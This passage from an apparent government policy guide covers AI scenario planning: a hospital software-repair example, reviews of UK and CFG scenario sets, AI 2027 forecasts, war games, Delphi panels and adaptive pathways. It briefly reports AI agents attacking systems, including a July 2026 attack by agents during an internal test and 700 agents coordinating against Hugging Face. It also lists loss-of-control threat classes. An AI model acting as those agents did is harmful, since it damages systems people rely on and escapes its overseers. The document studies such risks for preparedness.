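| Days | Restricted | Halved | Reject as incoherent |
| Days | Open | Full | Drop: too similar to Slow Progress |
| Days | Open | Halved | Reject as incoherent |
| Months | Restricted | Full | Drop: an easier version of Two Suppliers |
| Months | Restricted | Halved | Choose: "Two Suppliers" |
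| Months | Open | Full | Choose: "Open Season" |
| Months | Open | Halved | Save for a final, harsher test |

In the consistency check, the ministry rejects two combinations, because agents that need help every few days could not replace half the staff. It then chooses three of the remaining six, each of which would strain the rule in a different way.

In Slow Progress, people and agents find 600 flaws a month and the specialists keep up. In Open Season, attackers and defenders find 5,000 a month, so the backlog grows by 4,000 a month. In Two Suppliers, agents also find 5,000 a month but repair nearly all of them, until one supplier suspends its service. The specialists then face 2,500 flaws a month at hospitals that no longer have enough staff to help.

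The rule therefore fails in one future because there is too little capacity and in another because there is too much dependence. If the 30-day limit covered only the most dangerous tenth of flaws, the specialists would have at most 500 urgent repairs a month and could meet the deadline in all three futures. But the hospitals would still be unsafe in Open Season, where 4,000 lesser flaws a month would go unrepaired. The ministry has learned this without deciding which future is most likely.

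### How the first set has aged

Both sets describe 2030, so nobody can check their accuracy yet. But the 2023 team warned that parts of its work might soon become outdated, and events have already tested some of its assumptions.

| 2023 scenario | Main idea | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slower than many expected | Wrong about capability so far |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems, including malicious ones | Partly right: open models and AI-enabled attacks have spread, but the best systems are far more than moderately capable |
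| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Technology firms' narrow systems automate jobs | Right about the firms' dominance; the systems are general, and evidence of job losses is still limited |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Capable open-source models cause harm through misuse and accidents | Right about accidents, but closed models caused some of the most striking |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Very general systems spread fast, and one may be impossible to test fully | Closest on capability |

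The fourth row shows how a set can include a real danger but attach it to the wrong scenario. The 2023 team gave its scenario of unpredictable AI the highest score for public access and the lowest for safety. Its scenario of powerful, tightly held AI scored 4 out of 5 for safety. But the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents began in an internal test, so a department that had associated accidents mainly with open models would have been watching the wrong models. A month earlier, the Office had merged the two scenarios into Take-Off, which combines restricted access with the lowest security score.

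The 2026 team also fixed an inconsistency in the workforce scenario. The first version combined widespread automation with only moderate AI adoption, scored at 3. The new version raises the score to 5, because firms cannot replace large numbers of workers with systems they have not adopted. The first round of consistency checks, which involved over 70 experts, had missed the inconsistency.

### Was the lowest level already out of date?

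A capability score of 1 in the 2026 set represents the least that AI could plausibly do by 2030. AI systems at that level support scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". The Office adds that even these systems would be substantially more capable than those of 2026.

A result in mathematics tested that limit 26 days before the Office published its report. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about equal distances between points. The mathematician Daniel Litt called it a result "produced autonomously" by AI, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians puzzled over a famous problem for 80 years*. The Office's report cites a source accessed on 20 May, so its staff were probably still working on the text that day.

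Larger results followed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an internal system's proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question about 90 years old. In October the company released results on 372 open problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on roughly one in eleven. Computer-checkable proofs accompanied 42 per cent of the results, and OpenAI soon withdrew three of the others.

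The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is the most famous result but the weakest evidence about autonomy. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided the search that led to the proof, and the company's model Claude contributed a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). The solution on 2 December of the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operations on infinite-dimensional spaces, is much better evidence. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) explains that Anthropic credits the work to an internal Claude model, while the company's researchers confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. The proof passed three independent checking programs.

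In mathematics, AI had probably passed the Office's lower limit by September and had clearly passed it by 2 December, because a system that settles a decades-old problem on request has made a breakthrough in any ordinary sense. AI may not have passed the limit if "driving" breakthroughs means deciding what to investigate next. People still chose most of the questions, and outsiders have the prompts for only ten of the October results.

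The Office can fairly say in its defence that it treats "verifiable domains" (fields where a computer can check an answer) separately, and that AI outperforms experts in them even in its slowest trajectory. Its examples for that trajectory are software engineering, cyber security and optimisation. Mathematics appears only in the list for the middle trajectory. Both lists are examples, so the difference may be accidental, but a reader would reasonably conclude that AI would far outperform mathematicians by 2030 only if rapid progress continued.

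The lower limit may still be accurate for work that a computer cannot check. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) suggests that AI models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and yet struggle to plan a wedding. Consistent with this, METR found that none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations were useful.

The comparison is similar for task length. In the slowest trajectory, AI in 2030 completes checkable tasks that would take an expert days. METR's latest figure of 27 hours is already more than three working days. In the middle trajectory, the tasks would take a month (about 160 working hours) or longer. Public models would reach 160 hours in August 2027 at the recent doubling rate, or in May 2028 at the slower long-run rate. This trajectory also requires errors to be rare, which METR's measure does not show.

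The Office was not alone in underestimating AI's progress in mathematics. Williams reports that superforecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Expert opinion is therefore a poor basis for a lower limit. It is safer to assume that progress stops on the day of publication and describe what people could do by 2030 with the best systems already demonstrated, including unreleased ones. The team would have to ask developers about the unreleased systems.

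The capability scale should also be split in two, with one scale for work that can be checked and one for everything else. A single score forces the two to rise together. With separate scores, a team could describe AI that is brilliant at mathematics but poor at managing projects, which is closer to the AI of December 2026 than any of the five scenarios.

### A set for a different purpose

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used the same basic method to build ten scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. The UK set is a shared starting point for every department, from health to defence. CFG wanted to help policymakers govern advanced AI itself, so it focused on AI that speeds up AI research, the rivalry between the US and China, and control over the strongest models.

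CFG began with 25 factors and kept nine, each of which either happens or does not. It dropped factors that were mainly causes or effects of others. It left out job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how well AI can work alone. The UK team treated job losses as a separate uncertainty, so a labour ministry would get much more from its scenarios. A foreign ministry might prefer CFG's scenarios, which include a binding international agreement in some futures and a war over Taiwan in another.

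Nine yes-or-no factors produce 512 combinations. CFG rejected those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, it ruled out an all-out US-China AI race in which AI could not greatly speed up AI research, because neither government would then see enough reason to race. It grouped the remaining combinations into about ten types.

Another of its exclusions is more doubtful. CFG assumed that, without an international agreement, no developer could be at least a year ahead of everyone else while the best American developer was less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. These two conditions contradict each other if the leader is American, but both hold if the leader is Chinese. The rule removed a Chinese breakthrough from the initial list, though CFG later added a more widely distributed ending after strong Chinese models appeared. A consistency check should test whether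 two outcomes can coexist, but a team can easily use it to discard an outcome it merely finds hard to believe.

The sets also differ in whom their makers consulted. CFG consulted 20 outside experts, none with a direct industry affiliation, to keep commercial interests out. The UK's reviewers included people from Google DeepMind and IBM. A ministry would benefit from reading both sets, because developers have useful knowledge but also have reason to leave some things out.

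CFG's narratives proceed year by year and include numbers, so readers can check them sooner. In its fastest scenario, AI scores 1.21 on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, at the end of 2025. The actual record, by Epoch AI's count, was 1.13. In the slower scenarios, the score rises in small steps from 0.75 in 2024. By early 2026, a reader could see that this measure was following the faster group. The UK set has no numbers like these, so its users have to judge whether progress has "slowed".

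### The dispute over probabilities

Like the UK team, CFG considered attaching likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it. Climate researchers had the same argument after the UN's climate panel published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in 2000 without saying how likely any of them was. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* the following year that policymakers needed probabilities and would otherwise invent their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on choices people have yet to make, so researchers cannot estimate a scenario's probability as they would for a natural process.

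Schneider's worry applies to AI. A minister who can fund only one programme has to decide which future matters most, and will do so by instinct if nobody helps. Scenario reports also end up making judgements of likelihood anyway. The UK report predicts that frontier AI development will remain highly concentrated, which implies that Open Frontier, where many companies and countries compete, is less likely than the other scenarios. CFG's summary of its findings includes the heading "Non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". Numerical probabilities would serve readers better because readers could dispute them.

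But a probability for a whole scenario would mislead them in another way. Suppose a narrative has six main features, each with a 60 per cent chance given the ones before it. The chance of all six is 0.6⁶, or about 5 per cent, even though every step seems likely. Readers tend to think a detailed scenario more likely, because detail makes a story more convincing. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, one group of professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US–Soviet relations than a second group gave to the break alone.

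The most useful compromise is to assign probabilities to observable events but not to the narratives. A team could ask forecasters how likely it is that public models will complete month-long tasks by the end of 2027, then see which scenarios their forecasts support. The break-even reasoning used for early preparation also applies to spending decisions. The ministry needs to know only whether a future like Two Suppliers is likely enough to justify the cost of a second supplier of repair agents.

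### How sets go wrong

When a set has an obvious middle scenario, busy readers tend to treat it as the forecast. The UK team partly avoided this by writing two scenarios with the same middling capability and very different results. Readers could still be tempted to treat Augmented Growth as the forecast, since it has the middle capability score, a growing economy and the best security.

The extreme scenarios in a set can also be too close to the present, at the upper end as easily as at the lower. CFG estimates that the largest training run has grown four- to fivefold a year, yet even in its fastest scenario growth starts at 3.5-fold a year and then slows. CFG gives good physical reasons for this, including shortages of electricity and advanced chips, but its set therefore has no scenario in which the past trend continues.

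No set of scenarios will include every surprise. The Government Office for Science suggests adding shocks to the scenarios in an exercise: a policy that should work but fails, a trend that stops, or an event nobody expected. In one of its examples, safety checks agreed with developers fail because nobody can test a general system in every application. Teams could also revisit the combinations they rejected and ask what would have to happen for one to come true.

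Many sets of scenarios fail because nobody uses them. Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at the oil company Shell, wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985 that Shell's first scenarios merely combined obvious uncertainties and gave managers no basis for a decision. The UK's general scenarios carry the same risk, so the Office encourages departments to write versions for their own work.

The Department of Health and Social Care chose the three scenarios with the most capable AI, extended them further into the future and tested them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. This made the scenarios much more relevant to hospitals. But the department assumed that AI would become advanced and left out both scenarios in which progress slows, so it could not test whether its plans would waste money if AI developed more slowly than expected. Other teams should therefore keep at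 least one slow scenario.

### Whether scenarios improve decisions

The evidence that scenario planning improves decisions is limited, and little of it comes from governments. Experiments suggest that it can reduce overconfidence. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker found that business students usually gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013), by Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf, reported that students who went through a full scenario process were less swayed by how a problem was worded and did better on the study's measure of decision quality. Both studies used short classroom exercises, in conditions very different from those of a ministry that has to defend its budget for three years.

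Scenarios can also make judgement worse. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts work through possible futures for countries such as Canada and Japan. They came to find so many outcomes plausible that their probabilities added up to well over 100 per cent. The open-minded experts, who were normally the better forecasters, were especially prone to this. This is a good reason to collect people's forecasts at the start of a scenario workshop, before the stories can affect them.

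Studies have found that companies with stronger foresight tend to perform better. René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum (2018), for example, compared large firms' foresight practices in 2008 with their results seven years later and found that the better-prepared firms were more profitable. But this may be because well-run companies are better at both foresight and making money.

The published evidence on the UK's AI scenarios is mainly about demand. The Office reports that departments across government use the scenarios and regularly ask for them, but this does not show that they improved any policy. The government could test whether they do fairly cheaply. It could choose 20 teams that are about to write AI plans and randomly assign ten to work through the scenarios first. Reviewers who do not know which teams used the scenarios could then test all 20 plans against the same unexpected event.

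## Writing narratives and running exercises

In the hospital example, the ministry learned that its 30-day repair rule would fail if a supplier of AI agents suspended its service. A table of scenarios cannot show who would notice first, who could order the supplier to resume, or what hospitals would do in the meantime. To find out, officials can write the scenario as a story with specific dates, act it out, or work backwards from a future they want. They can also question a panel of experts or commission fiction. These methods expose gaps in plans well, but few organisers have measured whether they improve decisions, and a vivid story can make people overconfident.

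### A story with dates

The best-known AI narrative with dates is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Futures Project, a research group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. In it, an American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research while a Chinese rival follows close behind. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, beginning with the period up to mid-2025, then scrapped the draft and started again. Because each period had to begin with the consequences of the last, they had to work out an order of events, which a table of scenarios leaves open. After finishing an ending in which the race continues, they added a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises.

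Kokotajlo had written a similar narrative before, in his 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his co-author Scott Alexander says the post resembles a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Alexander is not a neutral judge, but OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the post.

*AI 2027* included numbers so that people could check the story. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive claims were on schedule. In July they raised the figure to about 75 per cent. The February figure was also 75 per cent when they averaged individual predictions instead of categories, though they trust that method less.

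An outside scorecard, *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, rates 27 of the story's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, and four as behind. The other 22 are only beginning to show results or cannot be tested yet. The success rate is 51 per cent across all the predictions, or 87 per cent among those with a clear result so far.

Kokotajlo pushed his forecasts back in late 2025, then began to bring them forward. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved his median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. He changed the date partly because of new data from METR, and partly because a new model had impressed him enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought such a system would need, from three years to one. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines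 Update* made the dates slightly earlier again.

The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. Three months earlier, the forecaster who expected it soonest had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly thanks to AI. If that is right, AI's acceleration of research is five months ahead of the story's schedule. But METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and outsiders cannot see much of its evidence. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors.

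Many readers misunderstood the title of AI 2027. When the story came out, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029 and 45 per cent later or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but she gives only a 30 per cent chance that AGI arrives by the end of that year, and her median is 2029. A ministry can use the story's sequence of events to test a plan without adopting its dates.

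### Writing the story of a policy

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (Turner and Kokotajlo, 2025) proposes that anyone who recommends a policy should write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each point, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone in the story is doing what best serves their interests.

They give the example of retraining workers whose jobs AI has automated. In a story where AI can do all office work, the writer has to say which jobs the workers move to and how long those jobs last before AI automates them too. Without those details, the policy sounds sensible because displaced workers found new jobs after earlier inventions. Someone who wants to "beat China" to AGI likewise has to describe what the winner does with a one-year lead.

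The test's inventors used it while writing a scenario in which the US and China agree to pause AI development. They realised that neither side could check whether the other had complied, because much of the technology needed for checking did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to build it, and gave this work a higher priority in their actual recommendations.

Suppose the health ministry plans to protect itself by hiring a second supplier of repair agents. It writes a story in which the first supplier suspends its service on Monday 5 March 2029, and by Tuesday every hospital has called the second. Idle computing power costs money, so the second supplier will have sold its spare capacity to someone else unless the ministry paid to reserve it. On Wednesday the second supplier's agents need access to hospital systems, and nobody has approved it. After an afternoon of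 writing, the ministry knows that it needs a reservation contract and advance approval for access.

However, the choice of scenario can decide whether a policy seems to work. Turner and Kokotajlo argue that making developers liable for harm would do little in *AI 2027*, where a company may lose control of its AI before any court can act. Liability might work much better against ordinary accidents, and they accept that people may reasonably test it in a different story. A ministry should therefore write each important policy into at least two of its scenarios, though even then a plausible story shows only that the policy could work.

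### Role-play

A writer controls every character, so the opponents in a story seldom do anything the writer did not think of. In a role-play, other people make the opponents' decisions. In Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Cambridge and Oxford began developing in the late 2010s, two teams play governments, such as the US and China, and two play technology companies.

Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides which AI research to fund. It can keep either choice secret. All teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done. A facilitator then decides the results, using scores for each team's budget, influence, military strength and cyber power. If a team builds the most advanced AI in the game, a dice roll usually helps decide whether that AI is safe.

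*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, which lasted about four and a half hours on average. Companies almost always raced when their research was public. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader near the end. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, and they often broke the agreements they made. Governments mostly reacted to harm that had already happened. Some acted firmly on safety early, then turned to other goals.

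The rules partly explain this, because the designers gave companies the advantage unless governments regulated early or invested in foresight. The games therefore cannot show that real companies would outpace real governments. The players' decisions are more informative. For example, hurried negotiations in the last turns usually failed, which gives a foreign ministry reason to draft terms and inspection methods before a crisis.

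The evidence is also thin. The three facilitators helped design the game and write the paper, and they had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. When the paper appeared, the team had not yet published its evaluation of what players learned.

### Working backwards

Backcasting means starting with a future that people want and working out how they could have got there. It is useful when officials can list many dangers but cannot say what success would look like. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day trial that RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington in June 2024. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress.

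The organisers gave each of two groups a hopeful scenario for 2045. In one, people govern themselves through an AI tool that gathers everyone's opinions, and robots do most daily tasks. In the other, ordinary humans live in harmony with AI-enhanced humans. Each group imagined that it had written a bestseller in 2045 explaining how things had gone so well, including what people did between 2025 and 2030. A journalist then interviewed the groups' spokespeople as if they had written the books.

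Working backwards from a desired future can show how much would have to happen to reach it. In the first scenario, the world economy grows twentyfold by 2045. That would take growth of about 16 per cent a year from 2025, and the participants were right to question it.

Over lunch, the organisers presented case studies of earlier technologies, including the power looms that helped to cut the real wages of British handloom weavers by more than half between 1806 and 1820. The groups then revised their accounts. In the morning they had mostly criticised the scenarios, but in the afternoon they discussed how to rebuild institutions and why regulators lack technical expertise.

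Lempert and colleagues think the history helped, but they did not formally evaluate it. Both groups heard the case studies, so the afternoon discussion may have been broader only because people had finished their criticisms. They suggest giving the history to some future groups and not others. The history also did not settle disagreements. Some participants thought regulation had killed innovation on the railways, while others blamed the unions.

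### Workshops and expert panels

A government can also bring ready-made scenarios to a meeting and ask what each would require of it. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a one-day meeting in Ottawa in March 2025, run by a Canadian think tank with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered five scenarios for 2030. The scenarios differed in how capable AI became, whether people could control it and how many developers were in the lead.

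In the mildest scenario, AI barely improves, and the suggested response is to encourage its use and strengthen cyber defences. Three of the others involve superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and the suggested response to each is international cooperation. Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that governments should start preparing for such systems to arrive within five years.

The organisers chose scenarios that would expose neglected risks, so the number involving superintelligence is not evidence that it is likely. The meeting got officials to discuss dangers that ordinary risk assessments tend to exclude. But someone should test an answer like "international cooperation" by writing the story, including who would sign first and how the others would check compliance. As a partial answer, Cass-Beggs and da Mota propose that if the leading powers refuse, other governments should prepare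 agreements that those powers can join later.

Senior or confident people can dominate a meeting. A Delphi study avoids this by having experts answer questionnaires separately, then usually showing them the group's anonymous answers before they answer again. A policy Delphi uses the same method to map disagreements instead of seeking a consensus. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 experts to join one on European AI policy in 2024. Of the 29 who responded, 22 answered in the first round, 19 in the second, and only 12 in both.

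Asking separately about each development's likelihood and desirability proved useful. 86 per cent of respondents wanted strong global institutions for governing AI by the end of the decade, but only 28 per cent thought they were likely. A ministry whose plan depends on such institutions therefore needs a fallback. The panel also rated six ways of keeping the AI Act up to date. It put money and staff for enforcement first and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision, last.

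Unlike in the usual method, Ojanen and colleagues let new people join in the second round and did not show anyone the full results of the first. Their study is therefore closer to two linked surveys, and it cannot show whether the experts would have changed their minds after seeing one another's reasons.

### Fiction as a policy tool

Ed Finn, founder of the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University, argues for fiction in *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He values what he calls "speculative specificity". A novelist who puts a new machine in a kitchen has to decide who owns it, who repairs it and what happens if there is an accident. These decisions can reveal side effects that a technical description leaves out.

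Finn's centre runs one- or two-day workshops in which engineers, social scientists, artists and writers imagine a future together. They choose its main features, then add a timeline, characters and conflicts. Over the next few weeks, each participant contributes a story, an essay or a piece of art. The centre also commissions short stories and asks an expert to respond to each. Ryan Calo, a legal scholar, wrote that one story led him to a connection in robotics law that "had never before occurred to me". This is a real result, but it comes from one expert, and Finn offers no systematic measure of the stories' effects.

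Casey Fiesler, a technology ethics scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder, uses creative speculation in teaching. Her Silicon Flatirons essay, *Innovating Like an Optimist, Preparing Like a Pessimist*, links this to how law students learn to spot every legal issue in a set of facts. A trainer could give officials a proposed AI service and ask them to identify whom it might harm, and they would not need to write well to do it.

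Fiction has its own biases. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) points out that fiction writers have to entertain, tend to give AI a body, and rarely face consequences for misleading readers. The 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face had no bodies and coordinated through a message board, which would be hard to make entertaining on film. A ministry that commissions a story should ask a technical expert to check it and should let the writer portray AI without a body.

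### When a story feels too likely

Suppose a story has five steps: a developer automates its research, it keeps the resulting model internal, someone steals a copy, the developer warns no one, and criminals use the copy to shut down hospitals. If each step has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, however convincing the details make it feel.

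The chance of a hospital shutdown is higher than 33 per cent, because criminals could cause one in other ways. If an independent route had a 20 per cent chance, the total would be 1 − (0.67 × 0.80), or 46 per cent. The ministry should base its hospital budget on the chance of a shutdown by any route, and use the story to find weak points.

Imagining several stories can also lead people to give them probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent, as Tetlock's experts did. One explanation is that splitting an outcome into parts brings more reasons for it to mind. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, people estimated that 58 per cent of deaths were from natural causes. When the researchers asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the estimates added up to 73 per cent.

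Scaling the probabilities back to 100 per cent only partly fixes the problem, so the organiser also needs the forecasts collected at the start for comparison. Suppose an official gives fast, medium and slow progress probabilities of 10, 30 and 60 per cent in the morning, and 30, 50 and 60 per cent after an afternoon of stories. Scaling the new figures down from their total of 140 gives 21, 36 and 43 per cent, but her probability for fast progress has still doubled. The organiser should ask what she learned that justifies the change, and prefer the morning's figure if she has only heard a gripping story.

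The organiser can also ask for a probability at each step and multiply the results, or have someone write an equally detailed story with the opposite ending. For important decisions, forecasters who did not attend the exercise should supply the probabilities.

### Whose imagination counts

Everyone who writes a policy makes assumptions about the world in which it will operate, often without noticing. The scholars Rafael Ramírez and Trudi Lang call these assumptions the "ghost scenario", according to a reply to Finn in *Looking Beyond the Ghost Scenario* (Issues in Science and Technology). In 2021, for example, the European Commission assumed that every AI system has an intended purpose. People with similar backgrounds are likely to share a ghost scenario and therefore fail to notice it.

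Most of the RAND participants already had ties to the organisers. Of the Intelligence Rising games played in person, 21 took place in the UK, seven in the US and none in China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players on the Chinese government and company teams usually acted as one without being told to. This may reflect how China works, or it may reflect what British and American players believe about China. All the conference games took place within the effective altruism movement, whose members are unusually worried about AI risk.

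The choice of participants can also determine which danger seems most important. In the European Delphi, 55 per cent of respondents listed the concentration of power in AI companies among the main risks to democratic societies, and 23 per cent listed the safety of advanced AI. The panel firmly rejected industry self-regulation, but only one person from industry answered in that round. By contrast, three of the five scenarios in Ottawa concerned superintelligence. A ministry that relied on only one of these exercises would probably start with a different problem depending on which one it used.

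Chatham House advises policymakers to ask whose interests an assumption serves. A ministry could also run the same exercise twice, once with developers' staff and once with nurses and hospital managers, and investigate any differences in the results. It could pay for rival stories too. *AI 2027* offered prizes for the best alternatives to its own.

### Choosing a method

The costs below are rough estimates, based where possible on the exercises described above.

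| What officials need to decide | Method | Rough cost | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a particular measure would work | Write its story in two scenarios | Two officials for a few days | Does anyone act against their own interests? |
| How rivals, suppliers or allies might respond | Role-play | Half a day for 8–12 people, plus a skilled facilitator | Did the rules guarantee the result? |
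| What to start now to reach a long-term goal | Backcasting | One day for a dozen people | How fast would everything have to change? |
| Which departments should prepare for an extreme event | Scenario workshop | One day for about 30 people | Who chose the scenarios? |
| Which policies experts want and which they expect | Policy Delphi | Two questionnaires for 20–30 experts | Which groups did not answer? |
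| How a technology might affect daily life | Commissioned fiction | A one- or two-day workshop and several weeks of writing | Is the detail technically sound? |

A small team with one week should write the story first, because writing it requires no outside participants. If the plan turns out to depend on someone else's cooperation, as the hospital plan depended on the second supplier's, the team can then invite someone who knows that business to play that role and try to refuse.

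## Turning scenarios into preparations

Writing a story about a suspended supplier showed the health ministry that it needed a reservation contract and advance approval for access to hospital systems. Most foresight teams only describe several futures and leave each department to work out what the government would have to be able to do in them. Mengesha and colleagues criticise the Government Office for Science's 2026 scenarios for exploring possible worlds without deriving the capabilities the government would need.

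Officials can often agree on such a list even when they disagree about the odds of the emergencies it is meant for.

### Plans that hold up in several futures

Planners usually make a prediction and then choose the plan that suits it best. Decision-making under deep uncertainty is a family of methods for choosing without an agreed prediction. In one of them, robust decision-making, analysts test a proposed plan in many possible futures, look for the conditions that make it fail, change the plan and test it again. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions". A plan is robust if it does acceptably in most of the futures tested.

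Suppose the health ministry is deciding whether to repair hospital software by hiring specialists, renting AI agents, or paying for some of each. It tests each plan in the three futures it built earlier: Slow Progress, where flaws are few; Two Suppliers, where a supplier of agents suspends its service; and Open Season, where attackers find thousands of flaws a month. The table shows invented yearly losses in millions of pounds, including the cost of each plan.

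| Plan | Slow Progress | Two Suppliers | Open Season | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists only | 10 | 40 | 300 | 240 |
| Agents only | 5 | 200 | 60 | 160 |
| Some of each | 20 | 50 | 90 | 30 |

A plan's regret in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss any plan would have in that future. The mixed plan is never the best, but its regret is at most £30 million. A ministry that planned only for Slow Progress, because it seemed most likely, would rent agents and risk a regret of £160 million.

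Probabilities can still help at the end. Renting agents alone has the lowest average loss of the three plans when the chance of a suspension is below a threshold, which is about 3 per cent if the only alternative to Two Suppliers is Slow Progress and about 17 per cent if it is Open Season. Officials do not need to agree on the exact chance of a suspension, only on whether it is clearly below the threshold.

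Analysts who have a computer model of the problem can test far more futures. An early study of climate policy compared carbon taxes and technology subsidies in 1,611 simulated futures and found that using both was the robust choice. Nobody has a comparable model of an AI emergency, so a government has to rely much more on structured judgement.

### How the Dutch plan for floods

The Netherlands uses a related method on a very large scale. In 2014 its government sent parliament a plan for flood protection and fresh water that looked ahead to 2100. The planners used four scenarios that varied the speed of climate change and the growth of the population and economy, because they could not know these in advance. They then developed 14 pathways, which are sequences of measures with points where the country could switch to a different course. The plan came with €17 billion to spend by 2028, according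 to *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management* (Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues, 2017).

Every measure eventually reaches a tipping point, when it no longer meets its objective. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) calls the timing of this point the measure's "sell-by date", and says that estimates of it only have to be roughly right. For example, planners might estimate that a barrier will be good enough for about 50 years, and for at least 40.

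Some Dutch measures are easy to adjust. For example, engineers add sand near the coast to reduce erosion and can change the amount every year. Other measures, such as widening rivers, take decades. The government keeps these options open by reserving the land they may need, so that no one builds there in the meantime.

The Delta Programme's *Adaptive delta management* explains how the Netherlands decides when to change its delta strategy. Experts from six institutions track eight indicators and report every year, and the government reviews the whole strategy every six years. In 2019, the minister started a research programme after the experts warned that sea level rise might be accelerating.

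Most of the evidence that the method works is about planning rather than flood protection. In a survey of 645 people who attended the programme's 2013 congress, 72 per cent said it had successfully connected short-term decisions with long-term goals, but only 47 per cent rated the pathways positively. Bloemen and some of his co-authors worked on the plans they assess. An official evaluation in 2016 found it too early to judge the benefits during construction, and de Jong, de Vries and Timmermans (2021), in *The practice of Adaptive Delta Management in the Netherlands*, still thought little was known about how the approach worked in practice. Haasnoot and colleagues point out that watching one plan cannot prove that a planning method works, because there is no rival plan running alongside it.

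The approach suits gradual changes such as sea level rise much better than rare events. Bloemen and colleagues report that natural variation in river flow could hide the effect of even rapid climate change for three or four decades. A government waiting for a clear trend in AI emergencies could face the same problem. AI also changes far faster than sea level. At the recent rate, METR's time horizon would double 20 times in the six years between Dutch reviews, so a government that copied the Dutch system would have to review its plans every few months.

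The Dutch also had the advantage of knowing roughly what they might have to do. They could raise dikes, move sand or widen rivers. Few governments have a similar list of options for AI.

### Scenarios and capabilities in a grid

In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues adapted capability-based planning, which defence planners use to decide what forces would be useful against many possible threats. The result is a grid with scenarios along one side and government capabilities along the other.

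The team chose four classes of threat and three axes for each class. Each axis has two values, so each class has eight combinations. They looked for a scenario to fit each combination.

| Threat class | Axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Is the AI in few hands or many? Is the harm tangible? Has AI repeatedly improved itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does somebody intend the outcome? Do they have authority to use the AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
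| AI and biology | Is the outcome intended? Is the use authorised? Is the AI in few hands or many? |
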